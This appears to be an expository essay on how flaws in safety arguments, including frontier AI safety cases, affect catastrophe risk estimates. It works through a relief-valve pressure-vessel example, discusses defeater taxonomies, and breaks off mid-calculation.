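# Kinds of flaw in a safety argument and the catastrophe risk each leaves

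## What a safety argument tells you, and what it leaves out

A safety argument is a chain of reasoning from evidence and assumptions to the conclusion that a system or experiment is safe enough. Engineers make such arguments about nuclear plants and aircraft, physicists have made them about particle colliders, and AI developers have begun to make them about their models. Some of these arguments put the chance of catastrophe at one in a million, one in a billion, or zero. That number is the risk if the argument is right. It doesn't include the chance that the argument is wrong, or how likely a catastrophe would be in that case.

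A safety case is a document that sets out an organisation's safety argument, with the evidence, for one system in one stated setting. Engineers also use the term "assurance case", which *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025), a paper on automated vehicles, treats as the wider concept because it can argue for properties other than safety. The British nuclear industry was the first to adopt safety cases formally, in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Elsewhere, assurance traditionally meant following fixed design rules. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s turned opinion against that approach, because a company could follow the rules without ever comprehensively assessing the safety of its own system.

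AI developers took up the idea of safety cases around 2024. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an "aspirational north star". By November, its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed them among the processes the company had introduced.

### The parts of a safety case

Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", the arguments give the reasons the system meets them, the evidence supports the arguments, and the scope sets the conditions under which the case holds. The system counts as unsafe until the developer shows otherwise. In their sketch for an imaginary AI model, the objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths below 10⁻⁷ (one in ten million) per year. The scope is a model that anyone with a free account can use. Once the model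 has improved by more than a fixed buffer, the case no longer applies and the developer has to write a new one.

When a safety objective is numerical, the argument can have a margin, which is the acceptable risk divided by the calculated risk. A developer who has to show a risk of at most 10⁻⁷ and calculates 10⁻⁹ has a margin of 100, so the true risk could be 100 times the calculated figure and still meet the objective.

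The top-level claim of a safety case is the final conclusion it has to establish. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025), the top-level claim is that deploying an AI system "does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". The paper uses an inability argument, which is that the system is safe because it lacks the capabilities it would need to cause the harm. Two narrower claims support the top-level claim: the system would not make attackers who use conventional methods more dangerous, and it poses no risk of novel kinds of attack. Further claims support those two, down to claims that rest directly on evidence such as a test result. A premise is a claim that the argument relies on, and an inference step is a move from premises to a further claim.

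One branch of Barrett and colleagues' hypothetical example claims that it takes at most seven days to detect a novel type of attack and take the AI offline. Three premises cover the stages: monitoring for incidents, revising the safety case, and running an emergency shutdown protocol. All three could be true and the seven-day claim could still fail, because it also requires each stage to follow the last without delay. Barrett and colleagues state that condition as a separate claim so that reviewers can see it and challenge it. The evidence for the last stage is a successful test of the shutdown protocol, which supports the claim only if the test resembled a real emergency. A reviewer might doubt that it did, on the grounds that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. A specific doubt like this, which would overturn a claim or a step if it proved right, is called a defeater.

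### The stated risk assumes a sound argument

Suppose that a report concludes that the probability of some catastrophe is one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, called it naive to adopt that figure directly, because the people who wrote the report are fallible and their argument might have a hidden flaw. (Ord and colleagues published the journal version in 2010.) What the report supplies is the probability of catastrophe given that its own argument is sound. Write X for "the catastrophe occurs", A for "the argument is sound" and ¬A for "the argument is not sound". Probability theory then gives

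P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A)

- P(X) is the probability that the catastrophe occurs, all things considered. A decision-maker needs this one.
- P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The report states this one.
- P(A) is the probability that the argument is sound, and P(¬A), which equals 1 − P(A), is the probability that it has a flaw.
- P(X|¬A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument has a flaw.

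In the paper's example, the report looks very solid, so the chance of a flaw is only one in a thousand, and the chance of catastrophe if there is a flaw is also one in a thousand. The first term is 10⁻⁹ × 0.999, or just under one in a billion. The second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³, or one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and about 99.9% of it comes from the second term. A developer with the margin of 100 described above and a limit of one in ten million would exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

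Making the stated risk smaller barely lowers the total risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) makes the same general point about low risk estimates for experiments, and mentions a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at a collider. Replacing 10⁻⁹ with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example reduces the total by about a tenth of one percent. Even a report that declares the catastrophe impossible only sets P(X|A) to zero and does not change the second term.

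Retractions of biomedical papers offer a rough check on whether one in a thousand is a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues report a raw retraction rate of about 6 in 100,000, but one statistical model put it between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal faced the scrutiny that the top ones do. Many flaws never lead to a retraction, so the true rate of serious error should be even higher. Biomedical papers are a loose proxy for safety reports, which may get much more checking or much less, but the comparison makes it hard to defend a chance of error anywhere near one in a billion.

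### Does uncertainty cut both ways?

One objection is that doubt about the argument could just as well lower the estimate. If the report may be wrong, perhaps the real risk is one in a trillion. Ord and colleagues concede that this objection would succeed for arbitrary risks. It fails when the stated risk is tiny, and rearranging the formula shows why:

P(X) − P(X|A) = P(¬A) × [P(X|¬A) − P(X|A)]

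Allowing for a flaw raises the estimate if catastrophe is more likely when the argument is flawed than when it is sound, and lowers it if catastrophe is less likely. A stated risk of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the estimate to fall. If the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand, the total would drop by 10⁻¹² if every possible flaw made catastrophe impossible, and rise by almost 10⁻³ if every flaw made it certain. The increases and decreases would cancel only if the probability of catastrophe averaged one in a billion across all the ways the argument could be flawed. There's no particular reason to expect that, since the one-in-a-billion figure came only from the argument itself.

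If the stated risk is 10%, however, the same two one-in-a-thousand figures lower the estimate to 9.99%. So the objection is right about ordinary risks, but the correction makes little difference to them.

The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* reaches the same answer by considering what to believe once an argument fails. In its example, an election model gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. A person who learns that the model has a bug falls back on what they would have believed without the model, which the essay puts at roughly 50%. In another example, doubt doesn't change the estimate. Bob holds one ticket in a lottery with a billion players. The lottery may be rigged, but there is no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance of winning stays at one in a billion.

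The lottery case matters here because nobody's starting belief about a catastrophe is 50%, and sometimes it is close to zero. Ord and colleagues give the example of dropping a pencil, which has no plausible way of ending the world and seems no more likely to do so than not dropping it. A value for P(X|¬A) therefore needs support, such as a known mechanism or a record of similar failures. Without that support, a guess of one in a thousand may sound modest but can make almost anything look dangerous.

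Ord and colleagues also apply the method to their own paper. If there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reports at face value, the estimate is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in ten million, which is still a hundred times the report's figure.

### A flawed argument can have a true conclusion

P(X|¬A) is hard to estimate because a flawed argument can have a true conclusion, and a false conclusion doesn't always lead to disaster. In the seven-day shutdown example, a delay between two of the stages would make the inference fail, but the claim would still be true if each stage ran faster than its limit and the actual response took only five days. If the response actually took nine days, the claim would be false, but a catastrophe would still require somebody to invent a novel attack, use the AI to carry it out, and get past whatever protects the targets. Anything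 that stops a hazard from becoming a catastrophe is a barrier, whether or not the argument relies on it, and barriers left out of the argument are one reason a flaw can be harmless. In a real case from physics, a collider's safety report contained a gap, but its conclusion appears to have been true, since the corrected analysis still put the risk extremely low.

The type of a defeater matters for the same reason. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three types: a rebutting defeater offers evidence that the claim is false, an undermining defeater questions the quality of the evidence for it, and an undercutting defeater questions the inference from that evidence to the claim. Only a rebutting defeater is in itself a reason to think the system is dangerous. A reviewer who upholds an undermining or undercutting defeater has learned that the argument gives less support than it seemed to, and is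 left with whatever they had reason to believe before reading it.

This is also why a confidence figure for a safety case cannot settle how much catastrophe risk remains. Barrett and colleagues compare such a figure to the track record of a weather forecaster whose predictions of sun are wrong one time in twenty, so confidence in a forecast of sun is 95%. But when that forecast fails, we know it wasn't sunny, whereas a failed safety argument may lead to no harm or to the catastrophe. The 95% figure doesn't show how the remaining 5% divides between those two outcomes.

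### Splitting the risk by kind of flaw

Ord and colleagues call P(X|¬A) the most difficult term in the formula to estimate, and they doubt that anyone has much idea what value to give it in the collider case. They estimate the chance of a flaw by asking separately whether the theory, the model and the calculation are adequate, but they don't divide P(X|¬A) in the same way. The term is plausibly hard to estimate partly because it averages over failures as different as a misplaced decimal point and an unknown physical process.

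The remedy is to split the second term as well:

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + Σₖ P(Fₖ) P(X|Fₖ)

Here Fₖ means "the argument contains a flaw of kind k", and the sum runs over five kinds:

- **Omitted hazard:** the argument never considers some way in which the catastrophe could happen.
- **False premise:** the argument relies on a statement about the world that is untrue.
- **Invalid inference:** a conclusion does not follow from its premises, even if they are true.
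- **Calculation error:** there is a mistake in arithmetic, units, code or transcription inside an otherwise adequate analysis.
- **Wrong scope:** someone uses the argument for a system, setting or period other than the one it holds for.

P(X|Fₖ) is the conditional catastrophe risk for that kind of flaw. From here on, we estimate P(Fₖ) and P(X|Fₖ) separately for each kind and then compare the products.

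Splitting the risk by kind of flaw can show which flaws are most worth reducing. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a flaw is still one in a thousand. Nine flaws in ten are calculation errors with a conditional catastrophe risk of one in a million, and the tenth is an omitted hazard with a conditional risk of one in a hundred. Calculation errors then contribute 9 × 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁶, or slightly less than one in a billion, and omitted hazards contribute 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻², or one in a million. The total is almost the same as before. Eliminating every calculation error would remove 90% of the flaws but less than 0.1% of the risk, while halving the chance of an omitted hazard would remove about half of the risk.

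If an argument contains several flaws at once, the sum counts some of the same risk twice, so the total is too high. When the estimates for every term are good, the total can be too low only if some flaw fits none of the five kinds.

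## Telling the five kinds of flaw apart

Separate estimates for each kind of flaw are useful only if two reviewers who find the same flaw would classify it the same way. A misplaced decimal point is easy to classify, but almost every other flaw is harder. The differences are easiest to see in a small invented argument that contains one flaw of each kind.

### A pressure vessel with two relief valves

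A chemical plant stores a liquid in a steel pressure vessel. About ten times a year the pressure climbs high enough to burst the vessel unless a relief valve opens. Engineers call each of these occasions a demand. The vessel has two relief valves, and either of them can release the pressure on its own. A burst counts as the catastrophe, and the plant accepts a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 a year. Its safety report argues as follows:

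- The vessel can burst only if the pressure climbs too high and both valves fail to open.
- There are 10 demands a year.
- Each valve fails once in 1,000 demands.
- The valves come from separate suppliers, so their failures are independent: when one valve fails, the other is no more likely to fail than usual.
- Both valves therefore fail together once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or one in a million.
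- With 10 demands a year, the risk of a burst is 10 × 10⁻⁶, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

The margin is 10. The scope is this vessel, holding the liquid it held when the engineers wrote the report. All of this is sound in the starting example, and each flaw below changes only one thing.

### Five questions in a fixed order

A reviewer can sort flaws by asking these questions in turn:

1. Is this the system and setting that the argument is about? If not, the flaw is wrong scope.
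2. Is every route to the catastrophe on the argument's list? If not, the flaw is an omitted hazard.
3. Is each premise true? If not, the flaw is a false premise.
4. Does each step follow from its premises? If not, the flaw is an invalid inference.
5. Are the sums right? If not, the flaw is a calculation error.

Scope comes first because a reviewer who skips it can spend a month confirming figures that may no longer apply to the plant. Suppose the plant starts to store a different liquid but keeps the old report as its safety argument. The engineers were right that, with the first liquid, the valves failed once in 1,000 demands and there were ten demands a year. But the second liquid might clog the valves, or boil more easily and cause more demands. To catch this, the reviewer has to compare the report with the plant as it is today.

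The report covers only one way the vessel could burst, which is from more pressure than it can hold in good condition. If the liquid slowly corrodes the steel, the wall can give way at ordinary pressure, which wouldn't open either valve. The report never mentions corrosion, so checking each of its sentences won't reveal the omission. The reviewer needs a separate list of the ways vessels burst, drawn from accident records or from people who run similar plants. If the engineers had considered corrosion and wrongly stated in the report that the liquid doesn't corrode steel, the flaw would be a false premise instead.

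A missing case can be an ordinary one. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) considers a system with two redundant parts, either of which is enough for safety. A sound argument has to cover the cases where only the first part works, only the second works, and both work, since the two might interfere with each other. For the vessel, the argument has to cover what happens when both valves open at once.

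For the third question, suppose that one of the valves really fails once in 10 demands because the supplier's tests were too gentle. The argument states the valve's failure rate, so the reviewer can check it by testing the valve. "True" here means accurate enough for the purpose. If a valve fails once in 900 demands, the stated rate is strictly wrong, but the conclusion barely changes and the margin easily covers the difference. Ord and colleagues similarly ask whether a theory or model is adequate rather than correct. An adequate model predicts the relevant features of the system at the required precision, as Newtonian mechanics does for many problems but not for the orbits of electrons.

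The fourth question is about the inference that the report marks with the word "so". Separate suppliers are a reason to think the valves don't share a manufacturing fault. But both valves draw from the same inlet pipe, and a blockage there would keep the pressure from reaching either one. Even if each valve fails as rarely as the report says and the suppliers are entirely separate, the valves could still tend to fail together, and testing one valve at a time would not reveal the problem.

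Finally, suppose the engineers multiply 10 by one in a million, but drop the zero from the 10 and report a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year. Anyone who repeats the multiplication correctly gets 1 in 100,000.

Some flaws fail more than one question. If the second liquid corrodes steel and the first did not, the old report has the wrong scope and also omits a hazard. The simplest rule is to record a flaw only under the first question it fails, so that nobody counts its risk twice. This flaw therefore counts as wrong scope. If the first liquid had also corroded steel, the flaw would have been in the report from the start and would count as an omitted hazard.

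A "no" doesn't end the review, because the same argument may contain other flaws. A clear "yes" is harder to get for some questions than for others. A reviewer can be certain that a multiplication is right, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that nobody can ever declare a hazard analysis perfect. On the second question, a reviewer can say at most that a good search found nothing more.

### How other schemes sort the same flaws

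Other authors divide flaws differently, mostly because they use the categories for different purposes. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations to estimate the chance that the argument is sound. The three types of defeater (rebutting, undermining and undercutting) sort doubts by the part of the argument they attack. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2025) wanted a checklist, so in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* they grouped the defeaters that people had actually raised against published safety arguments into seven categories. None of these works discusses the vessel, so the table applies their definitions to it.

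| Flaw in the vessel argument | Kind | Ord and colleagues | Type of defeater | Gohar and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The plant reuses the report for another liquid | Wrong scope | Model | Undermining or undercutting | Contextual |
| The report never considers corrosion | Omitted hazard | Model | Rebutting or undercutting | Contextual, requirements or uncertainty |
| One valve really fails once in 10 demands | False premise | Model | Undermining or rebutting | Evidence validity |
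| The engineers infer independence from separate suppliers | Invalid inference | Model | Undercutting | Logical or structural |
| The engineers slip in the multiplication | Calculation error | Calculation | Undercutting | Evidence validity |

#### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues explain their division with an asteroid that may hit the Earth. The theory is Newtonian mechanics or general relativity, which is too general to answer the question directly. Combining it with the observed positions, speeds and masses gives a model, and the calculations then turn the model into a probability of impact. Write T for "the theories are adequate", M for "the model is adequate" and C for "the calculations are correct". The probability that the argument is sound is then

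P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

The model term depends on the theory, since a model built on an inadequate theory is less likely to be adequate. Ord and colleagues treat the calculation term as independent because they assume that people make arithmetical mistakes at the same rate whether or not the model is adequate. A reviewer can therefore estimate the chance of a calculation error from general records of such errors, without understanding the physics.

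In Ord and colleagues' scheme, four of the five flaws in the vessel argument count as "model" flaws and none as "theory" flaws. This matters little for estimating how often arguments go wrong, but it's a problem for estimating what happens afterwards, because a valve that is worse than its test record gets the same label as a hazard that nobody thought of. Ord and colleagues do discuss differences within the category. A modeller can get the parameters wrong, leave out detail (such as an asteroid's inner structure) or set the boundary too narrowly (for instance, by ignoring the other planets). This last error is the closest thing in their scheme to an omitted hazard, and they illustrate it with Castle Bravo, a nuclear test that was far more powerful than its designers predicted. The scheme has no separate category for reuse in a new setting. Such reuse makes the model inadequate, but nothing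 in the scheme prompts anyone to look for it.

The scheme handles flaws of theory better than the five questions do, because the questions split them among different kinds. A mistaken law of physics is a false premise, while a process that physicists haven't discovered yet would probably show up as an omitted hazard. Ord and colleagues use Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth to show the boundary between theory and model. Kelvin calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the Earth's temperature and the rate at which it conducts heat. He left out the heat from radioactive decay, which nobody knew about. Ord and colleagues therefore call this a failure of theory, although the same omission today would be a failure of the model. This distinction is also useful for omitted hazards. A corrosion engineer would have spotted the gap in the vessel report within minutes, whereas nobody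 who reviewed Kelvin's estimate before the discovery of radioactivity could have told him about that source of heat. More reviewers with more varied backgrounds would therefore help with omissions like the vessel report's but do very little about ones like Kelvin's.

#### Rebutting, undermining and undercutting defeaters

Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, works through a software example. The claim is that a system is acceptably reliable, meaning its failure probability is below 1 in 1,000, with 99% statistical certainty. The evidence is that static analysis, an automated check of the source code, found no errors. A rebutting defeater would be that the code contains errors that static analysis can detect. An undermining defeater would be that the tool missed some errors, that somebody used it incorrectly, or that it did not check all the code.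 An undercutting defeater would be that the system can also fail because of timing errors or a mistaken specification, which static analysis does not detect.

That undercutting defeater looks very much like an omitted hazard, yet Goodenough also gives the presence of a hazard as his example of a rebutting defeater. Both labels make sense, because the same gap in a report can lead to either type of defeater, depending on what the reviewer knows. An engineer who has found corrosion in the vessel wall has evidence against the claim that the vessel is safe, which is a rebutting defeater. An engineer who only points out that the report covers a single cause of bursting has undercut the step from "both valves rarely fail" to "the vessel rarely bursts".

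The same is true of the valve that fails once in 10 demands. A reviewer who doubts the supplier's tests raises an undermining defeater against the evidence, and one with better test results can rebut the stated failure rate. Both the type of defeater and the kind of flaw are worth recording, because the first shows how far the reviewer's evidence goes and the second shows what is wrong with the argument.

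Authors also use the labels differently. Prakken's *An abstract framework for argumentation with structured arguments* defines undermining as an attack on any premise, while Goodenough restricts it to attacks on evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for a way of building assurance cases, has only two types of flaw and uses "undercutting" for evidence too weak to justify the claim. Goodenough would call some of those doubts undermining. A reviewer who receives a list of "undercutting defeaters" should check which definition its writer used.

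#### The 2025 taxonomy of real-world defeaters

Gohar and colleagues searched two decades of publications, from 2004 to 2024, and found usable defeaters for six safety arguments in ten papers. Some of the material came from their own work on small drones. Two of them sorted the defeaters independently and then agreed on seven categories, most of which have subtypes:

- Logical fallacies, such as circular arguments. The names come from Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, in *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*.
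- Contextual defeaters, such as a detached battery or wind that is stronger than anyone expected.
- Evidence validity, such as tests of a drone's maximum wind speed that left out turbulence.
- Requirements, when a safety requirement is missing, incorrect, ambiguous, outdated or inconsistent with another.
- Structural defeaters, such as a transmitter with no backup.
- Adversarial defeaters, such as deliberate jamming of the drone's communications.
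- Uncertainty, which runs from gaps in the data to unknown unknowns.

This scheme is the best of the three for finding omitted hazards, because its categories are largely places to look. For example, it has an adversarial category, while nothing in the five questions would remind a reviewer that somebody might shut the valves on purpose. A reviewer can go through this list while answering the second question. The scheme covers arithmetic much less. Gohar and colleagues mention "analysis errors" in passing as one source of bad evidence, and they have no separate category for a wrong sum.

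The taxonomy is weaker for sorting flaws. Gohar and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap and that the sample is small. A more serious problem is that several categories describe things that can go wrong with the system rather than with the argument. One of the structural examples is an electrical fault in a ground station that disables several parts at once, much as a blocked inlet pipe would disable both valves. But a shared pipe is part of the plant's design. If the engineers had mentioned it and added the chance of a blockage to their total, the argument would have no flaw, even though the pipe would be the same.

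*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, proposes a standard form for recording each defeater, with fields for who raised it, what it affects and when it applies. One completed card shows how much a single label can cover. It is for a drone that detects nearby aircraft by combining radar, optical sensors and the positions that other aircraft broadcast. The safety argument relies on several sensors giving redundancy, but combining badly calibrated sensors amplifies the errors they have in common. The card lists this under evidence validity. By the five questions, the step from "several sensors" to "redundancy" is an invalid inference, the same mistake as the step from separate suppliers to independent valves. The card also records an assumption that sensor noise behaves the same way in every environment. If that is untrue, it's a false premise,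 and fixing the inference would not remove it.

### Borders between the kinds

Almost any flaw can be rewritten as a false premise, so four of the five kinds could be reduced to the fifth. The vessel report relies on "the list of hazards is complete", "the vessel still holds the first liquid", "valves from separate suppliers fail independently" and "10 × 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻⁶". Stating these assumptions as premises would turn each flaw into a false premise.

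Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, shows that the rewriting achieves little when the flaw is an invalid inference. He gives a computer program three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and a thing is next to whatever its kind is next to. The program proves that the Desert Bank is next to a river. It can't detect that "bank" has changed meaning, because it handles only the form of the argument. Graydon makes the same point about a rule such as "if the code has passed review and its tests, it meets its deadlines". Engineers can enter the rule as a premise, and a proof checker will accept everything that follows from it, so a person still has to notice the bad reasoning.

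#### When an omitted hazard looks like a false premise

Graydon also examines the step that most safety arguments depend on. The argument is that engineers searched adequately for hazards and dealt with every hazard they found, so they have dealt with all the hazards. An accident from a hazard they missed would refute the conclusion without contradicting either premise. Cassano and Maibaum, in *Dotting the Is and Crossing the Ts*, use a shorter version of this argument to ask when a safety argument is properly formulated. The engineers could make the step valid by changing the first premise to "we have identified all the hazards", but Graydon replies that this only moves the uncertainty. If they missed corrosion, the omission is an invalid inference in the original wording and a false premise in the new wording, and the engineers have learned nothing about corrosion from the change.

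A reviewer would check "the list is complete" differently from an ordinary premise. The valve's failure rate can be measured, and every further test narrows the uncertainty. The evidence for completeness is a search that found nothing more. Such evidence can be very good, as in Graydon's example of a householder who opens her garage, sees no car and concludes that there isn't one. But she can see the whole garage, whereas nobody knows how big the space of possible hazards is. A reviewer who treats completeness as just another premise will therefore probably be too confident about it.

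Writing the premise down still helps, because it gives reviewers a specific claim to question. Bloomfield and colleagues describe an electrician who argues that a new light works because the bulb, the switch and the wiring are all fine. In their method, the electrician must add a separate claim that these are the only cases to consider. A reviewer can then attach a doubt to that claim. In their example, the doubt is that a part might work now and fail soon afterwards. Until somebody resolves it, the conclusion that the light works counts as "unsupported" rather than false. The reviewer still has to come up with the doubt by thinking about how lights fail.

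The objection that "the list of hazards may be incomplete" isn't worth much unless it names a specific hazard, because otherwise it applies to every safety argument. Gohar and colleagues make a similar complaint in *Defeater Cards*, that several published defeaters amount to little more than "Unless it doesn't work".

The distinction between an omitted hazard and a false premise matters most before anyone has found the flaw. A reviewer searching for omitted hazards needs to bring in outside knowledge instead of rereading the report. The reviewer can also make a different allowance for missing hazards than for premises that may be false, because corrosion bypasses both valves while a bad valve leaves the other one working. Once the reviewer has identified corrosion and can estimate how fast the wall is thinning, it hardly matters which of the two they call it.

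#### When wrong scope looks like a false premise

A statement in the report such as "the vessel holds the first liquid" becomes false when the plant changes the liquid. A reviewer who reads the report only once, after the change, can call this a false premise, because the check for false premises also finds it.

The distinction matters to whoever has to keep the argument valid. The valve's understated failure rate was wrong when the engineers wrote it down, and a good enough review could have caught it then. Wrong scope can appear years later, even if no one changes the report. No single review can rule it out, so the plant needs a rule requiring a new review whenever the liquid changes. The repairs also differ, because new data can correct a wrong failure rate, whereas a new liquid may change the failure rates, the number of demands and the list of hazards.

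Reports that never state their scope are harder to classify because the reviewer has to infer it from the evidence, such as which liquid the supplier used in the valve tests. The kind of flaw also depends on who extended the argument to a second liquid. If the engineers themselves wrote that the valves would work with the second liquid because they had worked with the first, the flaw is an invalid inference. Gohar and colleagues list a similar inference as a faulty analogy: a fixed-wing drone completed a mission in some environment, so a quadrotor will too. If a manager applies the engineers' old report to the second liquid, their reasoning is unaffected and the flaw is wrong scope.

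#### When a calculation error looks like something else

Strictly speaking, a wrong sum is an invalid inference, because the result doesn't follow from the inputs. A copying mistake can also count as a false premise under the rule of taking the first question that gets a "no". For example, if test records show that a valve fails once in 10 demands and an engineer types 1 in 1,000, the report contains an untrue statement about the valve.

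Calculation errors need an exception to that rule, which a practical test can define. A flaw is a calculation error if a second competent analyst, given the same sources and method, would correct the number by repeating the work. The lost zero and the mistyped failure rate count as calculation errors under this test. A supplier's misleading test record does not, because the second analyst would copy the same wrong figure from it.

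By this test, some of the flaws that Ord and colleagues count as calculation errors are of another kind. One example is the approximation a computer makes when it solves continuous equations at the points of a grid and fills in the values between them. If the code does what its author intended but the grid is too coarse to show a weak spot in the vessel wall, a second analyst who runs the same method will miss the weak spot too. The flaw is the false premise that the grid was fine enough. Ord and colleagues also list the 1996 explosion of an Ariane 5 rocket among computing errors, but the code responsible was left over from an earlier rocket, so the flaw looks more like wrong scope.

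The exception is only about how to find the flaw, not how much harm it can do. An engineer who mistypes 1 in 10 as 1 in 1,000 understates the risk just as much as one who believes a bad test that gives the same wrong figure.

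## Estimating the risk that each kind leaves

The harm a flaw can do depends on how much of the argument's protection it removes. In the vessel example, a vessel without relief valves would burst at the first demand, which comes after about five weeks on average. According to the safety report, each valve cuts the risk by a factor of 1,000.

A flaw might remove a little of this protection, one valve's entire share, or all of the protection. It might also leave both valves working while the vessel bursts for an unrelated reason. To compare the kinds fairly, suppose the reported risk is always 1 in 100,000 a year, against a limit of 1 in 10,000, and only the true risk varies. All figures for the plant are fictional.

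### Calculation errors and the margin

A typical calculation error changes a number in the report and leaves the vessel and its valves as they were. The true risk is then

true risk = stated risk × error factor

and the plant breaks its limit only if the error factor is larger than the margin, which is 10 here. If a slip made the stated figure 3 times too low, the true risk is 3 in 100,000, which is still acceptable. If it made the figure 100 times too low, the true risk is 1 in 1,000, or ten times the limit.

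Nobody knows the error factor in advance, so a reviewer has to assume a spread of possible values. One common choice is a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, note that reactor safety studies often choose it for their parameters. Suppose that slips overstate the risk as often as they understate it, with a standard deviation of half a power of ten. About two-thirds of slips then change the figure by a factor of roughly 3 or less in either direction. For a margin m and a standard deviation of s powers of ten, the chance that a slip breaks the limit is

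P(error factor > m) = 1 − Φ(log₁₀ m / s)

where Φ(z) is the chance that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z. With a margin of 10, the limit lies two standard deviations from the centre, and about 2% of slips exceed it. With a margin of 100 it lies four standard deviations out, and only about 3 slips in 100,000 exceed it.

This result relies on very large slips being extremely rare, and the record of scientific measurement is a reason to doubt that. Bailey (2016), in *Not Normal*, studied 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities to see how often two measurements of the same thing disagree by more than their stated uncertainties should allow. If errors followed a bell curve, disagreements of more than five standard deviations would occur about 6 times in 10 million. In comparisons between laboratories they occurred 12% of the time. The distributions that fitted best look like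 a bell curve in the middle but have much heavier tails. (Statisticians call them Student-t distributions, and these had two or three degrees of freedom.)

Bailey's data are only an analogy for slips in a safety report, because they include undiscovered physical effects as well as mistakes. The table shows how much the assumption matters. Both columns use a width of half a power of ten, and the heavy-tailed column uses two degrees of freedom.

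| Margin | Slips that break the limit, log-normal | Slips that break the limit, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 17% | 22% |
| 10 | 2.3% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1.3% |

A large margin therefore protects well against ordinary slips, but it may protect much less well against gross errors than the log-normal formula implies.

Breaking the limit is also different from bursting the vessel. The conditional catastrophe risk, P(X|F), is the average of the true risk over all the slips that could have happened. Under the log-normal assumption, the average error factor is 1.9, so P(X|F) is about 2 in 100,000 a year. The average is higher than the typical factor of 1 because understating the risk a hundredfold raises the average far more than overstating it a hundredfold lowers it. The 2007 paper by Bloomfield and colleagues shows the same effect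 in judgements of reliability. Widening the spread of possible failure rates while keeping the most likely rate at 0.003 raised the average to 0.01.

With the heavy-tailed assumption, about one slip in 200 would understate the risk by a factor of 100,000 or more, and the vessel would be almost sure to burst within a year. P(X|F) would then be at least 1 in 200. That seems too pessimistic for a slip that affects only the reported figure, because staff would soon notice a vessel in that state. The low estimate for calculation errors therefore depends on somebody noticing the enormous ones.

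### False premises

Suppose that one valve really fails once in 10 demands. The other valve works as the engineers believed, so the true risk is

10 demands a year × 1/10 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000 a year

This risk is 100 times the stated risk and ten times the limit. Even if the bad valve never opened, the risk would rise only to 1 in 100, because the good valve would still handle 999 demands out of 1,000.

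A reviewer can find a ceiling like this for any premise by setting it to its worst believable value and recalculating with the others unchanged. For example, if the pressure surged every day instead of ten times a year, the risk would be about 4 in 10,000. An error in the number of surges would therefore raise the risk less than a dead valve would, so the reviewer should check the valves first.

A flaw can leave much more risk when all the protection depends on one premise. *The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how often mathematical reasoning fails, repeats a story told by the mathematician Richard Hamming. A physicist asked him to check a calculation of the probability that a test bomb would ignite the whole atmosphere. Hamming reported that the arithmetic seemed correct, but that he couldn't vouch for the formulas for oxygen and nitrogen, since no experiment had reached the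 necessary energies. The physicist answered that he had wanted a check of the arithmetic, not the physics. Hamming's check could have caught an arithmetic error by a factor of 3 or 100. But if the formulas were wrong, there might have been no second safeguard to limit the damage.

### Invalid inferences

Now suppose that each valve fails once in 1,000 demands, as the report says, but a tenth of those failures come from a blockage in the shared inlet pipe that disables both valves. Both valves then fail together about once in 10,000 demands instead of once in a million. With 10 demands a year, the annual risk is about 1 in 1,000.

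The second valve still makes the pair ten times more reliable than a single valve, but the engineers had counted on a thousand times. If every failure disabled both valves, the second valve would add nothing and the risk would be 1 in 100. That is the highest risk this flaw can leave, and it is the same as for a dead valve because in both cases the plant has the protection of only one valve.

An invalid inference can also be harmless, since the valves may be independent for reasons the engineers never gave. Mathematics gives a rough idea of how often a bad argument has a true conclusion. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, counted the errors that the algebraist George Bergman had reported in 84 reviews of published papers. Twenty-eight reviews reported an error, but only 11 reported an incorrect result. In the other 17 papers, the proof was wrong but the theorem held. *The Existential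 Risk of Math Errors* collects historical examples of the same pattern and suggests that mathematicians have a good sense of which statements are true before they can prove them.

Experienced engineers may have a similar sense of which designs work. However, the essay also contrasts mathematics with psychology and sociology, where wrong methods usually do lead to wrong results, and it isn't clear which of these fields a safety argument most resembles. Even the pattern from mathematics would lower the estimate only a little. If the valves are independent after all in 6 cases out of 10, and share a tenth of their failures in the other 4, the average risk is

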